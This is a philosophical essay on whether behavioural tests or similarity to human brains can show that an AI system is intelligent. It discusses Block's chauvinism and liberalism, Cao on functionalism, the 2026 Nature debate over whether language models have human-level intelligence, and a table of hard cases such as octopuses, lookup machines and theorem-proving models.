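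A single real counterexample refutes the claim that two systems with the same capacity must have the same machinery. But if counterexamples are rare, a mismatch with the brain is still some evidence that a system lacks the capacity. The strength of that evidence depends on whether engineers face the same limits as evolution, which we cannot determine by surveying animals.

Rosa Cao, who proposed the contravariance principle with Daniel Yamins, questions how much freedom functionalism allows. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), she argues that a function limits which physical systems can perform it. If neurons were only on-off switches, silicon could easily replace them, because many materials can be made into such switches. But neuroscientists have found that much in the brain matters besides all-or-nothing electrical signals. The more of this activity is part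 of the function, the fewer things other than brains can perform it.

If Cao is right about some mental state, a network of simple units probably does not have it. A high neural similarity score would not show otherwise, because RSA and linear predictivity compare spike counts or blood-oxygen signals and leave out most of the activity that she considers important. Her argument is more plausible for some capacities than for others. Hunger depends on the body's chemistry, so a system without metabolism may only have something that resembles it. Addition does not depend on the body in this way, and proving theorems is more like addition than hunger.

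### Chauvinism and liberalism

Block called a theory of mind chauvinist if it denied minds to systems that have them, and liberal if it granted minds to systems that do not. He thought that attempts to avoid one error tend to lead to the other.

Suppose that having a mind depends only on the pattern of relations among inputs, states and outputs, whatever those are made of. Block imagines a rich sheik who takes over Bolivia's economy and arranges its flows of money to follow the same pattern as his own mind. The Bolivian economy would then have thoughts, which Block considers absurd. A philosopher could exclude Bolivia by specifying the inputs and outputs more closely, for example as light reaching the eyes and movements of the arms and legs. But this would also exclude any snake-like creature with a mind, which has no arms or legs.

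Requiring a system's psychology to be like ours excludes Block's imagined Martians, who differ from us as if a designer had made the opposite choice at each step. One species might rely on a large memory, for example, while the other works things out afresh. Block grants that anything with exactly our psychology shares our beliefs and other cognitive states, but he sees no good reason to require it. He mentions a "universal psychology" covering every creature with a mind as a possible way out, but its founders would already need some idea of which creatures have minds to choose which ones to study.

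Behavioural and neural criteria can both be chauvinist, excluding systems that are intelligent, or liberal, including systems that are not. Requiring a system to pass a test of typed conversation in English is chauvinist, and treating a pass as sufficient for intelligence may be liberal. Requiring neural alignment is also chauvinist, and treating it as sufficient is liberal whenever the comparison covers only a small part of the brain.

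Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, propose judging intelligence without using humans as the standard. They hold that a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it can use what it knows to reach many different goals in many different settings. People have this ability to some degree, but they cannot navigate by sonar, and nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea. AI systems are likely to have what they call strange intelligence, which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with failures that few people would make. So neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

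This definition avoids chauvinism but sets no threshold for counting as intelligent, because there are too many goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them. Suppose a machine scores 0.9 at proving theorems and 0.3 at finding its way around a city, and a person scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the two skills count equally, the person leads 0.65 to 0.60. If theorems count for 70 per cent, the machine leads 0.72 to 0.55. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that no single scale of intelligence exists. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose the weights, and the usual choice favours what people do.

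### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

The most prominent recent case for relying on behaviour is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who answer yes. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer understanding from conversation and problem-solving, and become more confident as the evidence accumulates. They think we should treat machines the same way.

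Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. Johnson, who described the commentary for the university, sets out three levels of evidence, the lowest of which is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading language models had reached the first two levels. They do not require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike design, since no person is perfect and the human brain is only one possible architecture.

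They also argue that a language model needs neither a body nor goals it sets itself to be intelligent. People would credit an alien with intelligence even if it communicated only by radio, they say, and the Oracle of Delphi would have been intelligent if it had really answered every question correctly, even though it spoke only when asked.

In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that we know more about other people than their behaviour, including that they have human brains and no hidden phones. Someone who sees apples in a shop is right to assume that they grew on a tree, but once she learns that a factory makes convincing imitations, she needs more than a glance to tell.

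Suppose, for illustration, that before any conversation we put the odds that a stranger is intelligent at 999 to 1, and the odds for an unfamiliar machine at 1 to 99. If good conversation is 100 times as likely from an intelligent system as from an unintelligent one, it raises the machine's odds to about even. But if engineers have learned to build unintelligent systems that converse well, good conversation may be only five times as likely from an intelligent one, and the machine's odds rise only to 5 to 99. The stranger is almost certainly intelligent either way. So one can demand more evidence from machines than from strangers without being prejudiced against machines.

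Maudlin goes further and says output alone could never be enough, because a lookup table could produce the same output. This does not follow from his own account of the inference. A table covering long conversations would not fit in the universe, so it is not a serious rival explanation for anything a real machine does. The rivals that matter are programs that could run, and better behavioural tests can rule out some of them.

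Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, sees a different asymmetry between people and machines. Nobody fully knows how the human mind produces its behaviour, so there is no rival to intelligence as an explanation of what people do. Engineers built language models, however, and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains what the models do without any appeal to intelligence. Before accepting that a machine is intelligent, he would want evidence that its known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

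If explaining how a system works showed that it was not intelligent, no physical system that scientists understood could be intelligent. People would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the workings of neurons. Saying that a language model predicts the next word also leaves open most of the question of whether it is intelligent, because predicting the next line of a correct proof may require working out the proof. In Johnson's account, Bergen says that researchers still lack a detailed explanation of how language models came to have their abilities.

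In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of another reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that Chen and colleagues confuse good performance with the processes behind it. They point out that pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they had never seen, yet no one concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. They also describe an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings.

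The news experiment is good evidence of a difference, but expressing confidence is itself behaviour. Researchers found the difference by recording more of what the models did, without looking at their internal activity. The experiment therefore supports making behavioural tests stricter more than abandoning behaviour as a standard.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that artificial general intelligence originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term. Daniel Story makes a related complaint on Daily Nous: the commentary starts from the common definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, but when critics point out that some of those tasks involve moving a body, it dismisses the requirement as a bias towards humans. Yet the definition itself refers to humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy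 blog's reply, concludes that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities, so the answer to the commentary's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

There is very strong evidence that language models can solve a wide range of hard intellectual problems. Whether this amounts to general intelligence depends partly on how much weight we give to acting in the physical world and pursuing one's own goals, and further test results will not settle that weighting.

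### Abilities without a human reference

Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount the proofs that language models had produced for some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They cite mathematicians, including Terence Tao, for the view that the models mainly searched and recombined existing techniques. They add that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them.

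Even if both points are right, the proofs were correct and solved open problems. A mathematician who solved one of those problems by recombining known techniques would still get credit for it.

Neither the Turing test nor neural alignment can measure a machine's ability to prove theorems that no mathematician could. In Turing's game, a player that solved an open problem on the spot would probably reveal itself as a machine. Neural alignment requires recordings of brains doing the same task, and nobody has recorded a brain finding such proofs. Researchers could scan mathematicians while they read a proof, but reading one is a different task from finding it. If a machine unlike a brain proved these theorems, it would refute the claim that a system must match the brain before surpassing it, at least for this ability. It would show little about other abilities, since a system that proves theorems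 may still be poor at finding its way around a city.

### Hard cases

The table applies both criteria to five systems, using a typed conversation to test behaviour and a comparison with human brains to test neural alignment. The last column gives the error someone would make by using the verdict to decide whether the system is intelligent.

| System | Typed conversation | Similarity to human brains | Possible error |
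|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus | Fails | Almost certainly fails | Both criteria are chauvinist |
| Lookup machine | Passes for an hour | Fails | Conversation is liberal, if looking up replies is not thinking |
| Exact simulation of a human brain | Passes | Passes | Both are liberal, if a simulation cannot think |
| Model of visual cortex that cannot act | Cannot take part | Passes for that area | Similarity is liberal |
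| Language model that proves theorems | Can pass if told to play a person | Falls short where researchers have tested it | Similarity is chauvinist, if proving theorems takes intelligence |

Both the embodied and the neural Turing test depend on the choice of reference species. An artificial octopus could pass both if researchers compared it with real octopuses. But they would first have to decide that octopuses are intelligent, which neither test can establish.

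The lookup machine fails the standard of neural alignment, and most people would agree that it should. But Block's Martians would fail for the same reason, that their internal processes don't resemble those of the human brain. The standard therefore does not distinguish a system that thinks differently from one that does not think.

The simulation passes every test that compares behaviour or activity, so those who deny that it thinks need another reason. Searle argues that it lacks the brain's causal powers. Block imagines a human body whose head contains a crowd of little men who each follow one simple rule and together reproduce a person's psychology. He accepts that this system could have beliefs and doubts only that it would have sensations such as pain. For Cao, whether the simulation thinks would depend on whether it included the brain's other activity as well as its electrical signals.

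Feather and colleagues would not call the visual model intelligent, because it cannot act and they require a model of a whole organism to match behaviour too. That requirement does not help with the theorem-prover, which can behave like a person only if it hides its ability.
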